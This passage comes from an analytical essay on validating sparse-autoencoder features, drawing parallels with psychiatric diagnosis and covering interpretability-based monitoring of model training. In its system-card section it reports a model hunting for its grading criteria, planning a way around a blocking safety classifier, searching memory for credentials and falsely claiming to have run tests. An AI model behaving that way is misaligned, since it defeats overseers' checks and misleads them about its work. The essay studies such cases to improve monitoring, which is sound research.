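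Evidence for a feature's label can also disagree with evidence for the feature itself. The "coffee" latent that also fired on "coffin" seemed to track the letters "coff", and steering it had matching effects. This is some evidence of a distinct feature, but it is also evidence against using the latent's activity to measure coffee. Conversely, a latent could measure Arabic almost perfectly while nothing later in the model uses it. Averaging the two kinds of evidence would hide both problems.

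### A framework for claims about networks

The nearest equivalent to the DSM's list in interpretability is Mechanistic Validity, a framework published as a website in 2026. The pages describing it list no author. They draw on psychological testing, experimental design, neuroscience, pharmacology and epidemiology, but not on psychiatric classification. The questions in the table come from Mechanistic Validity's *The Five Validity Types*, and the last column applies them to a "deception" latent.

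| Type | General question | Question about the latent |
|---|---|---|
| Construct | Is the claimed entity a coherent concept? | Did researchers say in advance what result would count against it? |
| Measurement | Is the instrument trustworthy? | Does another training run find the same latent? |
| Internal | Does the component do what the claim requires? | Does removing it reduce deception but leave other abilities alone? |
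| External | Does the claim hold beyond the tested conditions? | Does steering work on new kinds of prompt? |
| Interpretive | Does the evidence support the description? | Would "formal language" explain the results equally well? |

The five types of validity contain 27 criteria. A claim's results place it in one of five tiers, from "Proposed" to "Validated (within scope)". Under the weakest-link principle in Mechanistic Validity's *Verdicts*, the tier depends on the weakest type of validity, not the average, so excellent steering results cannot make up for an unreliable measurement. Mechanistic Validity's *Design Principles* also rejects any single summary score, because two claims with equal scores can have quite different gaps.

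*The Five Validity Types* states that no published work has reached the top tier, but Mechanistic Validity's *Case Studies* puts two results on toy models there. The pages also order the third and fourth tiers differently. The list of gaps is therefore more useful than the tier.

For SAE features as a class, that list is long. Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* rates them "weak" on all five types and places them between the two lowest tiers. It names three main gaps: whether other methods find the same features, whether other training runs find them, and whether researchers have ruled out other labels. It rates the strongest individual features somewhat higher.

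### Checking the "not tested" entries

The case study marks many criteria as not tested. As descriptions of the published research, several of these entries are wrong.

| Entry in the case study | Published test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody measures side effects of steering | Wu and colleagues scored fluency and instruction-following as well as the target concept | Stronger steering made models follow instructions less well |
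| Nobody tests latents on closely related concepts | Ronge and colleagues compared five coffee latents on lists of words written for each | The intended latent was the most active on two of the five lists |
| Nobody compares SAEs trained on different data | Peng and colleagues trained SAEs on five collections of text | Any two shared 26 to 59 percent of their directions |
| Nobody compares SAEs with other methods | Chanin and colleagues compared latents with linear probes | Some latents missed words that the probes caught |

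Correcting the entries would not improve the verdict much, because most of the results were mixed or poor. The results also come from particular samples of latents, so a researcher with one "deception" latent would still have to run the tests on it.

The case study's low rating for reliability is easier to defend. It uses the Jaccard index, which divides the number of items two sets share by the number of items in either. If two SAEs of equal size share 42 percent of their latents, as Paulo and Belrose found on Pythia, the index is

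$$\frac{0.42}{2 - 0.42} \approx 0.27 .$$

But the framework goes too far in treating low reliability as a limit on the validity of every individual result. Evidence about a latent's effects still counts even if the latent doesn't appear in other runs.

### Defensible settings, different findings

An entry on such a list can also depend on how researchers ran the test. The best evidence from 2026 is about circuits, sets of components and connections that together carry out a task.

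In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) studied how GPT-2 small picks the right name to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". He varied seven choices, including the ablation method and the evaluation metric, using only settings from published software. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement of which layers were most responsible and how many components were involved, the kind of statement a company might file under the EU AI Act.

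Of 15,840 combinations of settings, 7,561 produced a circuit. If $n_c$ of the $N$ resulting statements say the same thing $c$, the chance that two randomly chosen statements differ is

$$F = 1 - \frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c-1)}{N(N-1)} .$$

Mahale found that $F$ was 73.2 percent. The most common statement (41 percent of statements) attributed the behaviour to many components, mainly in early layers. The second most common (28 percent) attributed it to a few components, mainly in late layers.

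Much of this disagreement came from differences in circuit size. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and left size out of the statement, 27.1 percent of pairs still disagreed about the layers. Random circuits of matching size disagreed 38.2 percent of the time, so the method did find something in the model, though not very consistently. These figures cover one task on one small model.

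Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tested three tasks on three models. When they drew new samples from the same data, the resulting circuits overlapped with an average Jaccard index of 0.56. The researchers tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. Changing the method could reduce the overlap much further, to 0.07 in one case. The circuits in that case had only six and nine connections, with one in common, so a few borderline connections could have made a large difference. But part of the instability came from the model's behaviour. Even when the researchers measured a connection's effect exactly, its standard deviation across inputs was often about half its average.

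An audit can at least show when nobody has checked for such problems. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) presents an automated checklist for circuit explanations. The paper's example passed most criteria but had no results from other random starting points.

Circuits differ from SAE latents, but ablating a latent involves similar choices of passages, metric and method, so a researcher could repeat each test under several reasonable settings and record the share that give the same answer. If removing a "deception" latent has the predicted effect under only four of ten settings, the test should not count as a clear pass just because the published experiment used one of those four.

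### Comparing concepts and methods

Two measurements can agree because they track the same thing or because they share a flaw. In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed the multitrait-multimethod matrix to tell these cases apart. The researcher measures at least two traits by at least two methods and compares all the correlations between the measurements.

Stories contain many liars, so a "deception" latent might track fiction rather than deception. Suppose a researcher tests this by measuring both concepts on the same passages, once with SAE latents and once with linear probes trained on labelled examples. The correlations in this example are invented.

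| | SAE: deception | SAE: fiction | Probe: deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE: fiction | 0.60 | | |
| Probe: deception | 0.45 | 0.35 | |
| Probe: fiction | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

Let $r_{ia,ib}$ be the correlation between methods $a$ and $b$ when both measure concept $i$. It should be higher than the correlation between different concepts measured by different methods, as Mechanistic Validity explains:

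$$r_{ia,ib} > r_{ia,jb} \qquad (i \ne j).$$

The correlation between two measures of the same concept should also be higher than the correlation between different concepts measured by the same method. The two measures of fiction correlate at 0.70, which is higher than every other number in the table. The two measures of deception correlate at 0.45, only slightly above the 0.40 between the deception latent and the fiction probe. The deception latent correlates more strongly with the fiction latent (0.60) than with the deception probe.

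If the researcher had looked only at the 0.45, they might have reported moderate support for the label. The full table suggests that the latent responds partly to fiction, or that both latents share some quirk of the SAE, such as firing more on long passages. Repeating the measurements on true stories about liars and on fiction without deception would help tell these explanations apart.

The methods must also be sufficiently independent of each other. Training two SAEs with different seeds is running the same method twice. A probe is more independent, but it uses the same activations and possibly the same labelled text. Measuring the effects of ablation would be a better third method, because they depend on what the rest of the model does.

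### Two features, three rules

The published evidence is stronger for the "Golden Gate Bridge" latent from Claude 3 Sonnet than for a typical "deception" latent. According to the framework's case study, the Golden Gate Bridge latent's label matches its effects, although the large effects required unusually high activations. For "deception", it is unclear whether the model represents an intention to deceive or just a style of writing. Both latents still rank near the bottom under a weakest-link rule because of the tests nobody has run on them.

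To compare rules fairly, suppose researchers had run every test. The invented scores below go from 0 to 4, and 2 is a pass.

| Test | "Golden Gate Bridge" | "Deception" |
|---|---|---|
| Label fits new passages | 4 | 3 |
| Latent returns in new training runs | 1 | 4 |
| Result beats null controls | 3 | 4 |
| Feature is separate from its neighbours | 3 | 2 |
| Intervention has the predicted effect at normal strengths | 3 | 1 |
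| Results hold in new contexts and models | 2 | 3 |
| *Average* | *2.67* | *2.83* |

A third rule gives causal tests priority. A feature must pass the intervention test first, and only then does its average on the other tests count. The rules give these verdicts:

| Rule | "Golden Gate Bridge" | "Deception" |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest link | Fails | Fails |
| Average | Passes | Passes, with a higher score |
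| Causal tests first | Passes | Fails |

The averaging rule passes a "deception" feature even though intervening on it does not have the predicted effect. Its ranking also depends on the weights. If the intervention test has weight $w$ and the others have weight 1, the bridge feature comes out ahead when

$$13 + 3w > 16 + w ,$$

that is, when $w$ is above 1.5. An asterisk like the DSM's, with no number attached, would not determine which feature has more support. Averaging also counts some evidence twice if two tests depend on the same passages or the same weights.

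The weakest-link rule avoids this, but a mistake in any one test can make it reject a real feature. If a real feature has a 90 percent chance of passing each of six independent tests, it has only a 53 percent chance of passing them all. With 27 criteria and a 95 percent chance on each, the chance of passing them all falls to 25 percent. The rule makes more sense when wrongly accepting a feature would have serious consequences, because a false feature is very unlikely to pass every test.

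Putting causal tests first fits the argument that interventions are better evidence about causes than observations are. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, take a similar approach to explanations of neural networks. In their account, an explanation must be causal and falsifiable, and simplicity, resistance to ad hoc changes and success on new data then matter most in choosing among those that qualify. Bugaud, in *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*, has researchers test a prediction before they intervene. They test it blind on models they have not yet examined, which makes it harder to fit the explanation to the results afterwards.

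But a causal test can succeed for the wrong reason. Mechanistic Validity's *The Neuroscience Lens* gives the example of a bottleneck, a component that many computations pass through. Removing it impairs all of them, even though it does not carry out any particular one. Causal conclusions also rest on assumptions that papers often don't state. In another *Position* paper, from 2026, Lin and Liu audited ten interpretability papers and found that none had a section stating the assumptions behind its causal claims.

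None of the three rules depends on what the researcher is claiming. Researchers could instead list the tests that their claim requires and apply the weakest-link rule only to those. The claim that a feature is one of the model's basic units would require all six tests, so both features would fail. The claim that a mechanism holds the feature together would require the tests of its label, null controls, neighbours and effects. The bridge feature passes all four, but "deception" fails the test of effects. A detector for use on the same model needs an accurate label and good results in new contexts, and both features qualify. Researchers would have to choose the claim and its tests before seeing the results. Otherwise they could make any failed feature pass by switching to a claim that does not require the test it failed.

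## Using features that have not been validated

Most features will not pass every test that a strong claim requires, but developers want to use them anyway. Similarly, doctors treat depression every day without knowing whether it is one illness or several, and the diagnosis still helps them choose a treatment.

### What makes a category useful

Kendell and Jablensky wrote *Distinguishing Between the Validity and Utility of Psychiatric Diagnoses* partly because psychiatrists were using "validity" and "utility" as synonyms. Robert Spitzer, the main architect of DSM-III, even wrote "clinical utility (validity)". For Kendell and Jablensky, a diagnosis has utility if it gives non-trivial information about prognosis or response to treatment, or leads to testable claims about its biological and social correlates.

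Utility depends on the setting. A diagnosis of bipolar disorder helps staff on an acute ward decide who needs long-term medication. It may help less in a rehabilitation programme, where staff mainly want to know which residents take their medication and which upset the others.

Several definitions of the same disorder can also be useful, even if at most one is valid. The DSM-IV definition of schizophrenia predicts outcome well, largely because it requires the illness to have lasted some time, while a much broader "schizophrenia spectrum" is better for studying heritability. Similarly, a developer could use a narrow "deception" latent for one task and a broad one for another without deciding which is the real feature.

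Kendell and Jablensky apply this to research. A clinical trial can recruit patients by their syndrome, valid or not, because doctors will prescribe the drug to people with that syndrome. In a search for causes, a single symptom or an abnormal test result may be a better way to choose patients, because a category that mixes several illnesses could hide the cause of each.

The table applies the same reasoning to latents.

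| Use | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Suggesting a hypothesis | None in advance, if someone then tests the hypothesis without relying on the latent |
| Choosing transcripts for people to read | A higher share of relevant transcripts among those it flags than in a random sample |
| Running an unattended alarm | Recall and false-alarm rate on the text where it will run, measured again after each update to the model |
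| Steering a product | Measured effects and side effects at the strength in use |
| Stating what a model represents or thinks | Tests of the label, null controls, comparison with neighbouring latents, and effects at normal strengths |

Success at the practical tasks is not evidence for the last row. Ghosh and colleagues compared an SAE trained on 5 million tokens with one trained on 500 million. The first scored 0.81 for its explanations and 0.73 when a single latent had to predict a concept, while the second scored 0.78 and 0.67. Someone choosing by these scores would pick the SAE trained on less data, although latents from such small samples seldom reappear in the larger run.

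### Discovering concepts and detecting them

*Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* (Peng, Movva et al., 2025) argues that SAEs are good at finding concepts nobody had thought of, but less good at acting on concepts that researchers can already name.

Part of their evidence comes from Kantamneni and colleagues, who collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. They trained simple classifiers on the activations of Gemma 2 9B and on the latents of an SAE. The latents gave no advantage, even when labelled examples were scarce, unbalanced or partly wrong. Peng and colleagues suggest this is because an SAE's reconstruction contains less information than the original activations. After this result and a similar one in *AxBench*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team made SAE research a lower priority.

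Labels for real text contain mistakes, which could have distorted the comparison. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) avoids this problem by using artificial activations built from known features. Linear probes for the 4,096 most common features reached an average F1 of 0.974, while the best SAE design reached about 0.88. The gap therefore reflects a weakness of current SAEs, at least on data of this kind.

*Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) shows both sides of the trade-off. A probe predicted the model's errors in reconstructing direction with a score of 0.925, where 0.5 is chance, but no single latent passed the study's validation criteria for that task. But the SAE found separate latents for clean and auxiliary activity, which principal component analysis combined into one direction.

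A probe needs labelled examples, so someone has to know the concept before training it. Even an accurate probe does not show that the model uses the information. A probe that beats a latent at detecting deception is more useful, but not necessarily better validated.

SAEs have done better at suggesting hypotheses. Movva and colleagues looked for concepts in news headlines that predict reader engagement. They trained an SAE on numerical representations of the headlines, selected latents that predicted engagement, and had a language model describe each one. This method produced a larger number of statistically significant hypotheses than topic models or prompting a language model, and raters found its hypotheses more helpful.

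An unreliable latent does little harm here. If the latent for "protests" misses half of all headlines about protests, researchers can label new headlines by hand and test the hypothesis without it. The headlines have to be new because the best of several thousand latents will fit the original ones partly by chance. When a latent is used as an alarm, no later check catches the cases it misses.

Latents can also suggest hypotheses about the model itself. Peng and colleagues describe a study by Lindsey and colleagues of a model writing a rhyming couplet. After the model finished a line ending in "grab it", but before it began the next, latents for "rabbit" and for words rhyming with "it" were already active. The next line ended in "rabbit". This suggested that the model plans its rhymes ahead, and when Lindsey and colleagues intervened on the model, the results supported that hypothesis.

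### Dictionary features in system cards

AI companies publish reports called system cards with many of their new models. In its February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic described SAE features as one of several interpretability methods it had tried as practical tools. By April, Anthropic was using them on a large scale to monitor the training of Claude Mythos Preview:

1. An automated pipeline built contrasting texts for concepts such as deception, reward hacking and distress, and found latents that distinguished them. Researchers added others they had noticed in earlier investigations.
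2. For transcripts sampled during training, the researchers recorded each latent's highest activation.
3. They flagged transcripts on which this value was in the top 1 percent relative to a calibration set.
4. Claude grouped the flagged transcripts. The researchers dropped groups in which, for example, the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction.
5. People read the most worrying groups that remained.

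In one flagged transcript, a "strategic manipulation" latent was active while the model searched the file system for its task's grading criteria, which it eventually found.

Most of this pipeline's concepts were known in advance, and Peng and colleagues advise against using latents for known concepts. A probe trained on the same contrasting texts might have worked better, and the card's account of the pipeline does not compare the two. But the later steps catch many false alarms, so the latents only have to make the search easier.

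Suppose 200 of a million transcripts contain manipulation, and a latent flags 10,000 transcripts, including 120 of the 200. Only 1.2 percent of the flagged transcripts are relevant, but that is 60 times the rate in a random sample. The latent is useful for choosing which transcripts to read, but it would work poorly as an alarm without human review. The number of flags also can't be used to estimate how often the model manipulates people, because that number depends mostly on the threshold.

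In August 2025, Potts wrote in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that he still had no success story for interpretability in AI safety. His example was GPT-4o's extreme flattery of its users, which OpenAI detected from the model's behaviour and, as far as the public knows, fixed without analysing its internal mechanisms. Anthropic's April card partly answers him, since it reports that the company sometimes fixed training problems that the pipeline had found. But ordinary monitoring of the transcripts might have found the same problems.

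The company did not use the latents' activity as a direct training signal, which avoids teaching the model to evade them. It found that the effects of individual features often changed during post-training, so a latent that worked as an alarm on one version of the model might not work on the next.

By September, the equivalent section of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 relied instead on a natural language autoencoder, which takes the activations at one token and describes them in ordinary English. The section reports no SAE features.

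### When a label becomes a thing

Reification means assuming that a working category is a real thing because it has a name and a definition. Kendell and Jablensky describe how, once a diagnostic term such as "schizophrenia" is in general use, people assume that it names an entity that can explain the patient's symptoms. DSM-IV warned readers against assuming that its categories were discrete entities, but its official list and precise definitions encouraged that assumption.

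A latent can go through the same process in a few sentences. It fires on passages about manipulation, so somebody labels it "strategic manipulation". A researcher then writes that the model "represents" manipulation whenever the latent is active, and a reader concludes that the model was manipulating someone. The only evidence so far is that the latent fires on passages about manipulation. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding as a risk of using interpretability for safety.

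In an example from the April card, the model was supposed to delete some files but had no tool for doing so, so it emptied them instead. A latent labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active while the model considered emptying them. Anthropic then referred to an implied restriction that the model "internally represents as morally wrong". But the latent could also track situations in which a person would feel guilty, or passages in which somebody is about to break a rule, and its activity alone is not enough to tell which reading is right.

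Anthropic is more careful elsewhere in the card. After a safety classifier blocked a dangerous setting, the model planned a way around the block, and latents for evasion and secrecy became active. Descriptions from a second method suggested that the model regarded its workaround as legitimate. Anthropic concluded that the latents tracked evasion of a check, not a belief that evading it was wrong. It also warns that the second method can invent details.

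A latent's label can also mislead readers about what steering it will do. In one transcript, the model searched a computer's memory for login credentials while a latent labelled "unsafe and risky code" was active. Steering the latent in either direction reduced the searching. The model did the task by ordinary means when the latent was steered down, and identified the danger and refused when it was steered up. Anthropic suggests that the latent encodes both the forbidden act and a negative attitude to it. This fits the finding that the ten emotion directions most similar to the latent were all for negative emotions. However, the highest cosine similarity was only 0.13, and directions for emotions such as hatred and rage probably overlap, so the ten matches are probably not independent evidence.

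Reification can also make a latent's inactivity seem informative. In another episode, the model wrote an overly broad database query and got back an answer it was not supposed to see. No worrying latents were active when it wrote the query, and the card takes this as a sign that the query was an accident. This is weak evidence, because an SAE can easily lack the relevant latent.

Natural language autoencoders do not remove the problem and may make it harder to notice, because their output already reads like a statement about the model's thoughts. In the September card, the model claimed to have tested two game strategies although it had no tool for running code. The transcript alone shows that the claim was false. The evidence that the model knew this comes from autoencoder descriptions such as "never actually ran it in the session". Those could reflect knowledge that the model was using,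 or just information in the activations from which the autoencoder inferred what had happened.

At a planning conference in 2000, some psychiatrists suggested scoring each DSM diagnosis for how thoroughly researchers had validated it. Reports on features could similarly state what was measured and make no claim stronger than the tests support. The table shows how this would work for a latent with the invented number 4821.

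| Wording | Evidence required |
|---|---|
| "Latent 4821 was active" | The activation |
| "Latent 4821 detects text about manipulation" | Precision and recall on new text |
| "Latent 4821 contributes to searches for grading files" | Ablation at normal strengths, compared with matched latents |
| "The model has a feature for manipulation" | All of the above, plus null controls and tests against neighbouring latents |
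| "The model was trying to manipulate its graders" | Its behaviour in varied situations, in addition to any internal evidence |

A quick check is to replace the feature's label with its number and reread the sentence. "The model searched for the grading files because latent 4821 was active" obviously needs experimental support, but the same sentence with "strategic manipulation" in place of the number seems not to need any.

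The report should also say how many latents the researchers monitored. If they monitor 50 unrelated latents and each flags 1 percent of ordinary transcripts, about 40 percent of those transcripts will have at least one flag.

### Fifty years of validators

Anyone who recommends psychiatry's validation methods has to explain why those methods have confirmed so few diagnoses. Ghaemi and Ruffalo defend the classic validators in *Diagnostic Validators and the Question of What Really Exists* (Psychiatric Times), but they think only a few diagnoses satisfy them robustly. They name schizophrenia, bipolar disorder, obsessive-compulsive disorder and borderline personality disorder.

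*Psychiatric Diagnosis and the Endgame of Validity*, an essay on the same history, is more pessimistic. Robins and Guze's successors expected different kinds of evidence to converge on the same categories, but after fifty years the evidence is still mixed. The essay distinguishes "validated" (supported by evidence) from "valid" (true or real). DSM diagnoses have some support from validators and help with prediction, but they do not correspond to distinct disease mechanisms.

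If most psychiatric diagnoses are badly drawn, good tests should reject most of them, so a low pass rate does not show that the tests are bad. Medicine dropped many of its old categories, including dropsy and chlorosis, once doctors understood the underlying biology.

Psychiatry's larger failure was that it did little with the results. Ghaemi and Ruffalo complain that the criteria for major depression, generalized anxiety disorder and several other diagnoses have hardly changed since 1980. Clinics, insurers and research funders had already organized their work around the categories, and the validators could show that a category was weak but not what should replace it. Interpretability researchers should therefore expect many latents to fail validation, and decide beforehand what to do with the labels of those that fail.

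### What psychiatrists propose instead

Psychiatrists and philosophers have proposed several responses to this record. No published work appears to match their proposals with interpretability methods, so the comparisons below are tentative.

Ghaemi and Ruffalo want psychiatrists to make better use of the existing tests, with more attention to genetics and the course of illness and less to symptoms. The counterpart in interpretability is the work on null controls, retraining and benchmarks with known features. Ghaemi and Ruffalo object to replacing validity with utility, because psychiatrists once found it useful to classify homosexuality as a mental illness. They go too far when they add that anyone who sets validity aside is accepting falsehood, because a doctor can use a diagnosis without asserting that it names a distinct disease.

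HiTOP replaces diagnoses with dimensions arranged in levels, from specific behaviours through personality traits to broad groups of related syndromes. A patient who would receive three DSM diagnoses has high scores on several related dimensions, so the overlap between diagnoses is no longer puzzling. The closest equivalent in interpretability is to study continuous directions or whole subspaces, because unstable latents occupy subspaces that recur between training runs even when the latents themselves do not.

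Ghaemi and Ruffalo reply that dimensions built from symptoms describe patterns in data and may not correspond to any illness. Kendell and Jablensky had already pointed out that researchers would have to ask how many dimensions there are and whether they are valid. In the neutrino study, for example, the principal component was a good dimension, but it merged two properties.

RDoC starts with mechanisms and leaves diagnoses for later. The US National Institute of Mental Health designed it to fund research on functions such as attention and working memory, at levels from genes to behaviour. Critics worry that this approach neglects patients' own experience. Circuit research similarly starts with a task and traces the components responsible. This avoids some of the choices in training an SAE but introduces others, as the conflicting circuits found for a single task in GPT-2 showed.

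The psychologist Denny Borsboom and his collaborators developed symptom networks, which treat a disorder as a set of links between symptoms, so no underlying disease has to exist. Attribution graphs, which trace how latents affect one another and the output, allow a similar view of a model. Deception might have no latent of its own and consist of links between latents for a goal, a listener's beliefs and a false statement. But a patient can report insomnia directly, whereas each latent in an attribution graph may be a product of the method. A researcher who took this view of deception would still have to validate the linked latents.

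The philosopher Kathryn Tabb argues that validating diagnostic categories should no longer be the central project. She sees reification as only part of the problem, because categories shape research even when everyone regards them as provisional. Steven Hyman, a former director of the National Institute of Mental Health, noticed that few researchers were looking for treatments for the cognitive problems of schizophrenia, which are among its most disabling symptoms. The DSM criteria did not include these problems, and researchers designed studies around the criteria. Tabb wants researchers to study symptoms, risk factors and mechanisms directly, even when these cut across diagnoses.

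A list of labelled latents could narrow research in the same way. A team that monitors latents for deception and distress may overlook a dangerous behaviour that has no latent. The team could instead start from the behaviour and look for anything inside the model that predicts or changes it, an approach similar to Ronge and colleagues' advice to focus on reliable effects. Researchers would still need evidence that a circuit or probe captures what they think it does. Tabb's argument is therefore a reason to validate only the latents that a particular claim depends on.

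### What psychiatrists cannot do

From the nineteenth century, pathologists could confirm or refute many diagnoses at autopsy. Ghaemi and Ruffalo describe how Emil Kraepelin, Alois Alzheimer and others tried and failed to do the same for psychiatric syndromes. Robins and Guze introduced their validators as a substitute for this missing evidence.

Interpretability researchers can create their own evidence by testing SAEs on artificial data. *SynthSAEBench* uses data in which every feature is known in advance, so researchers can count how many an SAE finds, misses or merges. Psychiatrists have never had a group of patients whose true illnesses were known from the start. However, the benchmark tests the method rather than any particular latent in a commercial model. An SAE could also do well on artificial data and fail on a real model whose features are arranged differently.

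Potts argues that neural networks should be much easier to understand than biological systems, because they are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built. Barez and colleagues note, however, that people specify how a model learns but not what it learns. Still, a researcher can record every activation, remove any component and put it back, or retrain a model with one change to its data, whereas a psychiatrist cannot repeat a patient's childhood with one change.

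Some disagreements about features are much easier to settle than disagreements about diagnoses. Two laboratories that disagree about whether "sarcasm" and "irony" are separate features can run the same ablations on the same weights, whereas psychiatrists may need decades of follow-up and still be studying different patients. But these tests require access to the weights, so researchers outside Anthropic cannot check what its "guilt and shame" latent responds to, or how the model behaves without it, unless the company gives them access.

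Interpretability labels are also easier to abandon than diagnoses. Removing a diagnosis from the DSM can distress people who have built part of their identity around it and can affect their insurance. Nobody has a comparable stake in the label for latent 4821, so a developer can drop it as soon as it fails a test, if no alarms or safety reports depend on it yet.
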